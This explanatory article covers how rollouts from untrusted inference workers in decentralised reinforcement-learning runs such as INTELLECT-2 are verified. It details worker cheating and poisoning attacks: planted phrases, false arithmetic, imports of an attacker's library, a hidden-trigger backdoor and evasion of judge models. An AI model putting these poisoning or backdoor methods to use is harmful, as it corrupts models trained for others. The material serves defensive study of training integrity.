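# Verifying reinforcement-learning rollouts produced by untrusted inference workers

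## What is a rollout, and why get it from strangers' computers?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks. The model answers a set of problems, a program scores the answers, and the training software changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that answers like the good ones become more likely. Each recorded attempt is called a rollout. A training run needs thousands of rollouts for each weight update, and generating them usually takes more computation than the update itself. Since 2025, a few organisations have therefore generated rollouts on other people's computers, often strangers'. Those computers can send back anything, so verifying a rollout means checking, with much less computation than redoing the work, that it came from the right version of the model, answers the assigned problem, and has the correct score.

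### The training loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer ends. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, whatever stage it has reached. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy's weights saved after a given training step. A rollout consists of the prompt, the tokens the policy produced, the results of any tools it used, and the score.

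*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. A controller picks a batch of prompts, and the policy writes a group of answers to each. A checker scores every answer, by comparing it with a known solution for a mathematics problem or by running tests for a programming problem. The trainer, the party that updates the weights, converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the others in its group. The update makes tokens from answers with a positive advantage more probable and tokens from the rest less probable. The loop then repeats with new rollouts, because the old ones came from the policy before the update.

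Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for training across scattered machines, released INTELLECT-2, the best-known model of this kind, in May 2025. It has 32 billion weights and started from QwQ-32B, an open model that had already gone through a good deal of reinforcement learning. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe training it on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 Python programming problems, 285,000 tasks in all. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, less a small penalty for missing a requested length. They used a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares answers within a group as described above. Each training step used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 prompts. The prompts in the main run asked for between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, so at 6,000 tokens per rollout, one step would use about 25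 million tokens.

### Why the writing costs most, and who can do it

Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in a training step. In their own measurements the share was lower, at 49% for fairly short answers and 58% when the policy reasoned at length. In INTELLECT-2, the workers, which are the computers that write rollouts, did about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the trainer. Shares of time and amounts of arithmetic are not directly comparable, but by both measures rollouts are a large part of the work, and longer answers make that part larger.

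Wasted rollouts add to the computation needed. If all 16 answers to a prompt are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage in the group is zero and the trainer learns almost nothing from it. INTELLECT-2's workers had to keep generating answers until there was a full batch of groups with mixed scores. Jaghouar and colleagues expect inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) to take a growing share of the computation, since harder problems give fewer correct answers to learn from.

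Generating rollouts is also easy to split up. A worker needs only the model's weights and a prompt, and it never has to communicate with other workers. It needs far less memory than the trainer. According to Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards was enough to contribute. Training can be asynchronous, with workers generating rollouts from a slightly old checkpoint while the trainer keeps updating the model, so slow connections do limited harm. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-weight model, Jaghouar and colleagues let the workers fall up to four steps behind and saw the same improvement in scores as with no delay.

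Others have since built similar systems. Paid workers on the grail network generated the rollouts for a 1.5-billion-weight model (Templar Research, *grail-v0*). In July 2026, Miahi used 14 Macs in four countries to generate rollouts for a single data-centre chip, and the model's accuracy on unseen questions rose from 29% to 63% (*RL Post-Training on Macs*). Prime Intellect later drew more than 1,250 contributed graphics chips in three days, but used them to generate a dataset, not for a reinforcement-learning run.

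Outside workers aren't necessary for this kind of training. For its next model, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster of 512 chips. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44 of the cluster's machines did inference and 16 did training, so inference still took most of the computing. INTELLECT-2 also gained little over its starting point, QwQ-32B (78.8 against 76.6 on a 2024 mathematics competition), which Prime Intellect attributed to how much reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already had. The case for outside workers is about who supplies the computing, and using them requires verifying their work.

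### What travels between workers, validators and the trainer

INTELLECT-2 had three roles. Workers wrote rollouts, validators checked them, and the trainer updated the policy from the ones that passed.

A round began when the trainer sent a new 62 GB checkpoint to a set of relay servers, which passed it on in pieces. The transfer to all workers took 14 minutes on average. Each worker joined the pieces and computed a checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes. If it differed from the trainer's checksum, the worker discarded the file and waited for the next checkpoint.

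The worker then checked a central counter to see which training step still lacked rollouts. A formula based on the worker's address, the step and its number of earlier submissions determined which prompts it had to answer. It wrote the answers, scored them, and put everything into a file with a fingerprint of its internal calculations. After the upload, an entry on a public ledger prompted the validators to check the file. The trainer could load the file if it passed. A worker whose file failed was removed from the pool and slashed, meaning it lost a deposit or earned reward.

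In the run with shorter answers, the first file arrived about 10 minutes after the transfer ended, and enough checked rollouts for a batch were ready after about 22 minutes. The trainer also needed about 22 minutes for a step, so it was rarely idle. The drawback of overlapping all this work was that workers used weights at least two steps old.

### Why checking is faster than writing

A computer can run a language model in two modes. Decode writes new tokens one at a time, because each token has to exist before work on the next can start. Prefill processes all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, in one pass. A worker spends nearly all its time in decode, while a validator needs only prefill because it already has the finished text.

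Schreiber's *Inference Performance from First Principles* attributes the difference in speed to memory. A chip has to load the weights from memory before it can multiply by them. In decode, it loads all the weights for each token, leaving most of its arithmetic units idle. In prefill, it loads them once for the whole text. INTELLECT-2 has 62 GB of weights, so a worker generating only one 6,000-token answer would move about 370 terabytes of weights out of memory, while the validator would move 62 GB to check it. Both would do about the same amount of multiplication.

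A sensible worker generates many answers at once, though, because they can share each load of the weights. With 64 in parallel, the 370 terabytes shrink to about 6 per answer. Schreiber points out that at very large batch sizes, decode can come close to being limited by arithmetic rather than memory, as prefill is. So when Jaghouar and colleagues say their validator is up to 100 times faster than the worker, that is an upper limit, and the difference is smaller for a well-tuned worker.

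The validator compares hidden states. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, for every token. The model computes the next token's probabilities directly from the last layer's vector, which depends only on the weights and the text up to that point. Prefill over a finished answer therefore approximately reproduces the vectors that decode produced. Different chips and software round differently, so a validator has to accept a match within some tolerance. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced the fingerprint that INTELLECT-2's workers sent, a short summary of these vectors.

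### What a worker can falsify

The owner of a worker controls the machine completely, so the file may not contain what the software should have produced.

- The worker can run a different model. A smaller one writes faster and fits on cheaper hardware.
- It can run the right model at lower precision, with every weight rounded to fewer bits. INTELLECT-2 called for 16 bits, and 4-bit weights would need a quarter of the memory. Low precision is only cheating if the organisers asked for something else; Miahi's Macs ran at 8 bits by design.
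- It can keep using an old checkpoint and skip the 62 GB download.
- It can swap the assigned prompt for an easier one, or for one it has already answered.
- It can tamper with the tokens, by cutting an answer short or editing it afterwards.
- It can invent tool results. INTELLECT-2 had no tools, but Miahi's policy answered biomedical questions by searching 16 million paper abstracts, and whatever the search returned became part of the rollout.
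- It can report a false score. INTELLECT-2's workers checked the mathematics and ran the programming tests on their own machines.

Hidden states help check the first three of these but provide little evidence about the others. Prefill works on any text, so a worker can write an answer with a small model, run the correct policy over it, and send a genuine fingerprint. Templar Research caught workers on grail doing this. Some also changed the opening words of an answer to include the solution, so the policy had no reasoning left to do and the answers became suspiciously short.

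### Three kinds of bad worker

A faulty worker has an honest owner, but its download may be corrupt or its software may have a bug. Even healthy machines can produce different results. Senghaas and colleagues found that, within one cluster and with identical weights, their inference and training software could assign significantly different probabilities to the same tokens, and that runs could crash several days in if the trainer did not correct for this. Miahi compared the probabilities from the Macs with the trainer's, again with identical weights, and the ratio between them fell outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 for 6.5% of tokens, compared with 3.1% when both programs ran on one data-centre chip. A check that treats every discrepancy as fraud would reject many honest workers.

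Other owners want the pay without the work and don't care what happens to the policy. How strongly they are tempted to cheat depends on the pay rules. On grail, a worker's score grows with the fourth power of its share of valid rollouts, so doubling the share multiplies the score by sixteen before the network divides up the rewards. Templar Research chose this rule to encourage fast machines and to make it pointless for one owner to pose as several. The rule did encourage speed. The top worker delivered more than 7,000 rollouts in a six-minute window, compared with about 128 for the standard software on one data-centre chip. But the rule pays just as much for rollouts from a smaller model if nobody notices the substitution. Because these owners respond to money, random checks with a large enough penalty can make cheating unprofitable.

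A saboteur wants to ruin the policy or plant some behaviour in it. To them, a lost deposit is just an expense, and a few accepted files may be enough. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a study of attacks on decentralised GRPO, describes malicious answers that made honest participants' models produce arbitrary tokens after as few as 20 training iterations. A saboteur may also be willing to run the correct model in full if they can do the damage through the prompt or the score.

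A validator can't tell from the submitted file why a worker used an old checkpoint. The cause could be a broken download, a lazy owner or a deliberate attack, and INTELLECT-2 penalized all three the same way. It included a checksum on the weights largely to keep honest owners from being penalized for a damaged download.

### What the organisers still had to trust

In INTELLECT-2, untrusted workers only generated rollouts. The training cluster, validators and relay servers were all trusted machines. Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting workers pass the weights to one another but decided against it, partly because each worker would have seen its peers' IP addresses. A central orchestrator handed out tasks, and a central discovery service kept the list of workers. Jaghouar and colleagues call both potential single points of failure and planned to replace them with a peer-to-peer design.

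GRPO needs the probability that the policy gave to each token. The trainer computed these probabilities from its own weights because those from the workers' inference software had turned out to be unstable. This also prevented workers from biasing the update by misreporting the probabilities. Workers' owners, in turn, had to accept the validators' verdict and could lose a deposit and a place in the run if it went against them.

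## What can a false rollout do to the policy?

A rollout affects the policy only through its tokens and its score. If an answer scores better than the others in its group, the trainer makes all of its tokens more probable, whoever wrote them. A saboteur can therefore put almost anything into an answer that still ends correctly, and in experiments small models learned the inserted content within tens of training steps. A worker that saves compute by using a smaller model or cutting rollouts short usually does less damage, and the damage may not show for a hundred steps or more.

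### One score for the whole answer

GRPO computes the advantage of answer *i* in a group as

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is the answer's score, μ is the mean score of the group and σ is the standard deviation. Take a group of four answers with scores 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, the winner's advantage is 3.87.

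That one number, the advantage, sets how hard the trainer pushes every token in the answer, up or down. Sound reasoning and a planted phrase beside it both get 1.73, but in practice the planted phrase moves more. The push on a token's logit (its raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities) is the advantage times 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.17, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets 1.73. This helps the policy learn from a lucky idea in an honest rollout, but in a false rollout it makes the policy learn fastest from words it was unlikely to write.

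Some training runs also score intermediate steps. Gensyn notes that these scores still cover only certain points in a solution, so a worker could plant text between those points.

### Why foreign text counts in full

Importance sampling is a standard correction for learning from text that another model wrote. The trainer multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by the probability the policy gives the token, divided by the probability the writer gave it. Suppose a worker deliberately inserts a phrase, so the writer's probability is 1, and the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.001. The correction shrinks that token's contribution to a thousandth of its original size.

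INTELLECT-2's trainer didn't apply this weight. GRPO does contain a ratio of probabilities, but that ratio limits how much the policy changes while the trainer updates it. Importance sampling corrects for the gap between the writer and the trainer's starting policy. Li (2025) draws this distinction in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of an open-source training library.

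INTELLECT-2's trainer computed these probabilities only from its own weights, so the ratio compared the policy at the start of the step with the same policy as it changed. The ratio therefore began at one for every token, foreign or not. Jaghouar and colleagues capped it at 1.2 for tokens with a positive advantage and at 4 for tokens with a negative one, which kept the updates stable but did not protect against foreign text. The trainer made eight updates per step with 512 rollouts each, enough to use each of the 4,096 rollouts once, so the ratio had little time to move away from one.

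Using the writer's probabilities would create a different problem, because only the worker can supply them. A worker that planted a word with certainty can report a probability of 0.001 for it, which returns the weight to one. If the worker reports an even lower probability, the word counts extra. The trainer can't calculate the true probability because it doesn't know which model wrote the text. If the trainer runs the assigned checkpoint over the planted phrase, it gets that checkpoint's low probability and again a weight near one.

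Prime Intellect's later documentation for PRIME-RL, the training software behind INTELLECT-2, describes dividing by the rollout's probability under the policy that generated it and capping the result. This works if the workers report honestly. If the workers are untrusted, the organisers have to establish which model generated the text before the trainer uses it.

### What poisoned answers taught honest models

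*Hail to the Thief*, which Gensyn published with the Université de Neuchâtel in November 2025, was the first study of this kind of poisoning. Its setting has no central trainer. Each machine, or node, has its own model, writes answers, sends them to all other nodes, and trains on everything it receives. Each node also scores the answers itself. The attackers know the correct results and can copy from worked solutions.

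The main experiments used four nodes, one of them malicious, so 25% of the answers came from the attacker. The models had 1.5 billion weights. Three of the attacks used grade-school mathematics problems, and the fourth used problems the model had to solve in Python. Each step used 32 prompts with 12 answers per prompt, and the researchers ran every experiment five times for 100 steps. The attackers always kept the format and the final result correct, because the score depended only on those.

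| What the attacker sent | Effect on the honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase at the start of the reasoning | Almost 100% of answers contained it by about step 40 | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| False arithmetic (2 and 2 make 5) | Success rate of about 90% | Did not stop it | Attack worked until about step 50, then the models unlearned it |
| Programs that import the attacker's code library | Success rate above 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
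| Correct but overlong answers | Answers more than doubled in length | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The arithmetic attack shows how a false statement can earn full marks. In one poisoned solution, milk costs 2 × $2 = $5, but the next line adds $4, so the total is correct. The honest models learned the error but not the correction. One calculated that two rides plus two rides make five, used the five in later steps and gave the wrong number of tickets. On new questions that needed this sum, the honest models' accuracy fell significantly. Part of the remaining 10% was also damage, since the models sometimes wrote other wrong results, such as 2 + 2 = 3.

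The library attack had the lowest success rate, partly because many problems needed none of the four functions in the attacker's library. Some models called a function that the library didn't have. The success rate was still above 50%, which is serious because the imported code can be harmless during training and its owner can change it once people are using the model.

An organiser who watched only the training scores would have seen a clear drop during the library attack and a slight one during the phrase attack. Hiding the correct answers from the nodes didn't weaken the attacks, because the attackers treated the model's most frequent answer as correct.

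### How much poison it takes

The advantage formula shows roughly how strongly poisoned answers can push the policy. If all the poisoned answers in a group are correct and all the honest ones are wrong, the combined push of the poisoned answers is proportional to √(f(1 − f)), where f is their share of the group. The push is largest when half the group is poisoned. It is still 80% of that maximum when one answer in five is poisoned, and 55% when one in twelve is.

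The attack is weaker when honest answers are also correct. With three poisoned answers in a group of 12, each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73 if all nine honest answers are wrong. That advantage falls to 0.85 if four of the nine are right, and to zero if all nine are right. The attack therefore works best early in training or on hard problems, when correct answers are rare.

In the experiments, the phrase attack failed at very low malicious shares when several nodes answered the same prompt. When each node wrote the whole group of answers for its own prompts, the arithmetic attack lost little effectiveness as the malicious share fell. In that arrangement, the attacker also writes the answers that the poisoned ones compete with, so honest nodes can't dilute the group.

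INTELLECT-2 seems to have been closer to the second arrangement. Its workers reported advantages as well as scores, and a worker can compute an advantage only if it has the whole group.

On larger models, with 3 billion parameters, most attacks took effect a little later, but their success rate still passed 50% after 20 steps. The library attack worked about as well as on the smaller models, and the overlong answers had a much larger effect. Gensyn's researchers also tried a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the original model. At penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.1, it gave minimal protection and slowed honest learning. INTELLECT-2 used a weight of 0.001.

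### The two defences, and why overlong answers got through

In the token check, each node runs the answers it receives through its own model in a single prefill pass. Honest nodes sampled only from the 50 most probable next tokens, so any token outside the top 50 marks an answer as false. The check takes little compute, and it stopped the planted phrase and the library. It missed the false arithmetic because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2+2=", at least for a small model.

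The other defence is a separate 14-billion-parameter model that judges each answer, and any answer it rejects scores zero. How well this works depends on the judge and its instructions. When the 14-billion model wrote a criticism before deciding, it accepted 1.5% of the false-arithmetic answers and 3.75% of those with a planted phrase, but only 75% of good honest solutions. Without the written criticism, it accepted 95% of the honest solutions and 86% of the answers with a planted phrase. A 32-billion judge accepted 96% of honest solutions and very little false arithmetic, but it also accepted 37% of the answers with a planted phrase, often because its criticism didn't mention the irrelevant text.

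None of the attackers tried to get around a defence, so these figures are probably optimistic. Gensyn notes that an attacker could add text designed to manipulate the judge. The researchers also tried using the policy as its own judge, but training did not reward correct verdicts, and the models ended up accepting everything.

Neither defence stopped the overlong answers, because the policy had written every token, the reasoning was sound and the result was right. A hidden-state fingerprint would match too. The attacker had cheated by picking only the longest correct answers out of many, and no check on a single rollout can find the ones it threw away. A length limit suited to the task reduces the damage. If the organisers fix the random draws in advance, a worker can't keep trying until it gets the answer it wants.

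The token check also requires every node to have the same model. If the nodes train different models, a token that is improbable under one node's model may be likely under the model that generated it. Each node would then need a copy of every participant's model to check tokens, which isn't practical, so the judge is the only remaining check.

### From equal peers to one trusted trainer

Some of INTELLECT-2's differences from this setting help the defender. It has one official policy, so a validator can run the exact checkpoint the worker should have used and apply a much stricter test than the top-50 check. The validator can also reject a file before any training happens.

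The attack would probably also work more slowly. INTELLECT-2's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.0000003, about 1/67 of the rate in the poisoning experiments. Its starting model was already good at mathematics, so honest answers were often correct and a poisoned one would have had less of an advantage. The score also fell by 0.0003 points for each token over or under the requested length, so a poisoned answer 2,000 tokens too long would have lost 0.6 of the single point it could earn.

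Other differences help the attacker. All the damage goes into one policy, and there are no independently trained copies to compare it with. INTELLECT-2's workers also scored their own answers, and validators checked only that the reported scores and advantages were within set bounds. An attacker who can report a false score doesn't need a correct answer. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.87, so bounds can limit how strongly training reinforces an answer, but a wrong answer can still get a positive advantage.

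The attack enters training the same way in both settings, because the trainer treats text from an untrusted source as the policy's own attempt. According to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), GRPO is nearly immune to poisoned human preference data because it uses none. That argument assumes a trusted compute provider, and the paper cites the attack on decentralised GRPO as a case outside that assumption.

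An attacker who can change the prompts can plant a backdoor even when trusted computers do the generation and scoring. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, mixed 200 poisoned prompts into training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 and left the generation and scoring untouched. They trained five models with GRPO. When a prompt contained a hidden trigger, the models complied with harmful requests 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones. The backdoor wasn't visible in task scores either. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.0 on mathematics after poisoned training and 64.7 after clean training. A worker that could replace its assigned prompts might do similar damage while using the correct policy and sampling honestly.

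### Rollouts from the wrong model

A lazy worker returns answers from a smaller, older or less precise model. It plants nothing in them, and the harm comes from the mismatch between that model and the policy.

*Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) separates out a part of the update, the drift, that would remain even if every answer had the same advantage. With honest sampling the drift averages zero. If the policy gives a word a probability of 50%, the word turns up half the time, and the upward pushes when it appears cancel the downward pushes when it doesn't. If the worker's model gives the word 70%, it turns up too often, and a push of 0.2 times the advantage is left over on average. When the advantage is positive, this moves the policy towards the worker's model, as if the trainer were fine-tuning on the worker's text. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group but not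 over the answers that share a particular opening, so the drift doesn't disappear.

One experiment tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model with grade-school math. It created a strong mismatch by adding noise to the weights of the model writing the rollouts until about a tenth of its tokens differed from the policy's choices, and by letting that model fall four steps behind the policy. With a learning rate of 0.000005, two uncorrected runs collapsed at steps 41 and 44, and their scores fell to almost zero.

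At a lower learning rate, the damage took longer to appear. For 120 steps, the uncorrected run scored 0.79, slightly better than a run with no mismatch (0.78) and clearly better than runs with a correction (0.73 and 0.74). A longer run collapsed at step 184. There was no sign of this in the score during the first 120 steps, but the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, had already fallen to 0.22, compared with 0.35 in the run without mismatch.

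Using 8-bit weights, a more ordinary shortcut, did no visible harm. With the same four-step delay, uncorrected training didn't collapse in 120 steps, and it scored 0.82 against 0.77 with the correction. This fits with the trial for INTELLECT-2, where a delay of up to four steps made no difference. A later collapse is still possible, since the noisy run also looked healthy at step 120.

A collapse doesn't prove that rollouts were false. Jaghouar and colleagues saw their trial runs collapse soon after entropy began to rise, and once traced a collapse to a software option that compiles the model to run faster.

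Results with smaller models are mixed. In *F-TIS* (2026), a 1.5-billion-weight model and a 3-billion-weight model trained on each other's answers as if they were their own, and both ended up significantly worse than when they trained alone. But *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) reports that a larger model learned faster and ended up better than with standard GRPO when a smaller model wrote some of the answers in each group early in training. The smaller model's answers added variety, and the trainer then phased them out.

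The trainer in that experiment knew which answers came from the smaller model and stopped using them in time. *CoDistill-GRPO* (2026) also trains a large model on a small one's rollouts, and uses the small model's token probabilities to correct for the difference between the two models. A worker that secretly substitutes a smaller model does not disclose which model produced the rollouts or report that model's true token probabilities.

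A weaker model also wastes computation. If it solves 20% of the problems it gets, about 3% of its groups of 16 contain no correct answer. If it solves only 5%, about 44% do. Apart from the length penalty, those groups give the trainer nothing to learn from.

When Fanucci and El Hassani dropped the tokens on which worker and policy disagreed, the drift was about three and a half times as large as with no correction, because the remaining tokens were a biased selection. Their method instead gives the worker and the trainer the same random numbers for every token. The trainer works out which token its policy would have drawn with those numbers and trains on that token, keeping the worker's text only as context, so it doesn't need the worker's probabilities. In a run on their open network in late 2026, 161 accounts supplied rollouts for a 9-billion-parameter model over 158 steps. The trainer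 replaced 1.2% of the tokens, and the model improved on all eight benchmarks.

The method should also make it harder to plant a phrase, because the trainer never trains on a word that its own policy wouldn't have drawn. But the advantage still comes from the worker's answer, and Fanucci and El Hassani don't guarantee that they can detect a forger who samples most tokens honestly.

### Answers cut short

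A worker can also save computation by ending its answers early. An answer that stops before reaching a result gets a score of zero, so the trainer lowers the probability of all the reasoning before the cut, including the good parts.

INTELLECT-2's length penalty doesn't protect against this if a worker truncates every answer in a group. If the prompt asked for 6,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens lost 1.5 points and scored −0.5, less than a wrong answer of the right length. But the advantage depends only on differences within the group. If a worker cuts all 16 answers to 1,000 tokens, they all lose the same 1.5 points, and the loss cancels out when the trainer subtracts the mean. If only one is correct, its advantage is still 3.87, and the update favours a 1,000-token answer to a prompt that asked for 6,000. A validator has to catch this by checking that the policy was reasonably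 likely to stop where each answer ends.

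## Why not rerun every rollout, or trust the worker's chip?

Rerunning a rollout and requiring a bit-for-bit match works when both machines have the same type of chip, run the same software and process the same number of requests together. An open pool of strangers' computers guarantees none of these conditions. Accepting rollouts only from chips that sign a statement of which program they ran would exclude many contributors, who don't own the data-centre chips this requires. The worker also has the most to gain from forging a statement and has physical access to the chip that signs it.

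### Why the same calculation gives different numbers

Graphics chips (GPUs) round when they add, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, fewer than a GPU does. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, though their true sum is zero.

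Running a language model consists mostly of adding up long lists of products. A GPU often splits a list among its cores and then combines their sums. Horace He found that cores finishing in a random order isn't the cause of varying results, although it is a common explanation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gives identical bits every time.

The cause is the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The way the software splits each sum depends partly on the batch size, so the numbers for one request depend on how many others arrived at the same moment.

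These tiny differences can change the text. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model. The server always took the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so every answer should have been the same, but there were 80 different answers. They all agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers could then diverge further, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

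Rollouts usually involve random sampling. Even if the worker and validator share a seed, and so use the same random numbers, they compute slightly different probabilities and occasionally pick different tokens.

Changing the type of GPU has a larger effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on four benchmarks using NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 chips. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of problems got different greedy answers on at least one pair of chips. The software chooses different kernels (the programs that do the arithmetic) for each chip. The chips' matrix units also add up products in undocumented ways that change between generations.

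Their measurements explain why long answers almost never match. At about 1% of positions, the top token was no more than about 10% more likely than the runner-up. Moving to another chip typically changed the ratio between the two probabilities by about 6%. The top token would therefore change at roughly 0.3% of positions, since the shift has to exceed the gap and favor the runner-up. The chance of at least one such change is about 59% over 300 tokens and 95% over 1,000. INTELLECT-2's rollouts often ran to several thousand tokens, so a validator that regenerated them on a different chip would nearly always get different text from an honest worker's.

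### Kernels that fix the order

A batch-invariant kernel adds up a request's numbers in the same order however many other requests share the batch. For matrix multiplication, He did this by using one kernel configuration for every batch size. For attention, the part of the model that looks back over earlier tokens, He also had to change how the tokens are split up. Suppose 1,000 earlier tokens are in memory. Standard software splits them into a number of parts that depends on the load, for example four parts of 250, so the boundaries move when the load changes. If the part size is fixed at 256, for example, the split is always three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

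In the first version, the new kernels lengthened a test in vLLM, a widely used inference program, from 26 seconds to 55. Some work on attention reduced this to 42 seconds, about 62% more than the original. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a rival to vLLM, reduced the extra time to about 34%. Some setups slow down much more. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the deterministic modes of both programs on two larger models, each spread over four H100s, where each output token took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as usual.

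Xin and colleagues reduced the slowdown to between 1.04 and 1.17 times. They noticed that many fast kernels already give the same bits for any batch, and that the variation comes from how the software chooses among kernels. Their system finds the few batch-dependent values that affect this choice and sets them to fixed values before the server starts. The *DeepSeek-V4* model report (2026) also describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead. The slowdown is therefore no longer a strong argument against exact reruns, at least for an organisation that can tune its own servers.

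These kernels help training even when the workers are trusted. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, a trainer that used standard software to recompute the probabilities of a rollout's tokens exactly matched between 1% and 48% of the worker's values. With the same fixed kernels on both sides, it matched all of them, and rollouts took 3% longer per token. A GRPO run that collapsed with standard software stayed stable with the fixed kernels. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) aligns the trainer and the workers in a similar way, with about 25% overhead for the training loop.

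### What both sides have to share

He's kernels remove the effect of batch size only. A different GPU or a different version of the software can still give different bits.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that reruns can give identical bits with the software in its normal, fast mode. The reruns must use the same GPU model, software versions, number format for the weights and kernels that read it, number of GPUs sharing each layer, and batch size. With all of these fixed, the bits matched even on two separate cards of the same model in different companies' data centres, and the content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The exception was a few kernels for heavily compressed weights, where the order of additions varied at random. Cankaya concludes that a worker needs to record only one extra number each time it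 runs the model, the batch size, because everything else stays constant while the server runs.

This could work well for a data centre with thousands of identical machines, which is the kind of case Cankaya has in mind, for example when checking an arms-control agreement between rival states. In an open pool, the validator would need a matching machine for every combination of card, card count and software that workers use. The organisers could admit only one combination, but then they would lose many of the contributors they wanted.

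Exact matching also threatens the validator's speed advantage, because prefill and decode usually run different kernels. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested this by generating answers, running prefill over the finished text in a separate copy of the program, and comparing the scores for every possible next token. vLLM's normal mode gave identical scores at 53 of 384 positions for Llama-3.1-8B and 5 of 384 for Gemma-3-4B. Its batch-invariant mode matched at all 384 positions for Llama, but still at only 5 for Gemma with the faster of its two attention kernels. A validator that required exact matches using that mode and kernel would have rejected almost every honest Gemma rollout.

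Qin and colleagues built an inference engine that matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and wrote a machine-checked proof of most of the design. The engine runs on one GPU and is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang. Its guarantee doesn't extend to other hardware, number formats or compiler versions.

Getting identical results from different GPUs requires giving up the matrix units that make them fast. Cooper and colleagues used the chips' ordinary arithmetic units, which follow a published standard for 32-bit numbers, and made the order of additions depend only on the size of the matrices. The model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, then produced identical results on all three chips. Greedy answers matched on every problem except one, where two tokens tied exactly on the H100.

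That is enough for a check that compares only tokens, but hidden states still differed because Cooper and colleagues hadn't fixed the order of additions in attention. The gap between the top two tokens' scores was identical to the last bit on the H100 and the other two chips at only 9.6% of positions, so a fingerprint that had to match exactly would still fail.

A validator can also imitate the worker's GPU in software. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the rounding and addition order of three generations of NVIDIA chips and reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. Cankaya's emulator predicted every bit of a full pass through a 4-billion-weight model. With imitation, the validator doesn't need to own every type of card, but it is far slower than using a GPU, so it suits occasional disputes better than routinely checking thousands of rollouts per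 step.

### Two workers and a referee

Refereed delegation replaces the trusted validator with a second worker. Two workers do the same job, and if they return the same result, the organisers accept it. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), Gensyn's version of this idea, settles a dispute in two stages. First, both workers send hashes, or short checksums, of their intermediate states, and the referee finds the first step where the hashes differ. In a rollout, that step would be a particular token. Then the workers send hashes for every operation within that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree. If they agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee redoes that operation, which takes around a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. If they disagree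 about which operation comes next or which weights it uses, the referee can settle the matter from the model's published structure and the hashes.

The guarantee holds if at least one worker is honest, so it doesn't need an honest majority. However, honest workers must produce identical bits, or the referee would rule against an honest worker for using a different GPU. They must also use the same sampling seed, since otherwise they would generate different answers.

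Gensyn wrote the RepOps library to produce bit-identical results across GPUs by performing additions in a fixed order, in 32-bit arithmetic. On an A100, Llama-3.1-8B took 98% longer with RepOps than with ordinary 32-bit software. Running a rollout on two workers would therefore take about as much compute as four ordinary runs, before any disputes. The 32-bit weights also need twice the memory of the 16-bit weights INTELLECT-2 used. The 2025 version of RepOps ran on a single GPU, but Gensyn has since released a runtime that splits models of up to 72 billion weights over several GPUs and still gives identical output on the hardware it supports. The runtime uses the method in Gensyn's *Introducing Judge*, which describes a service in which models evaluate answers.

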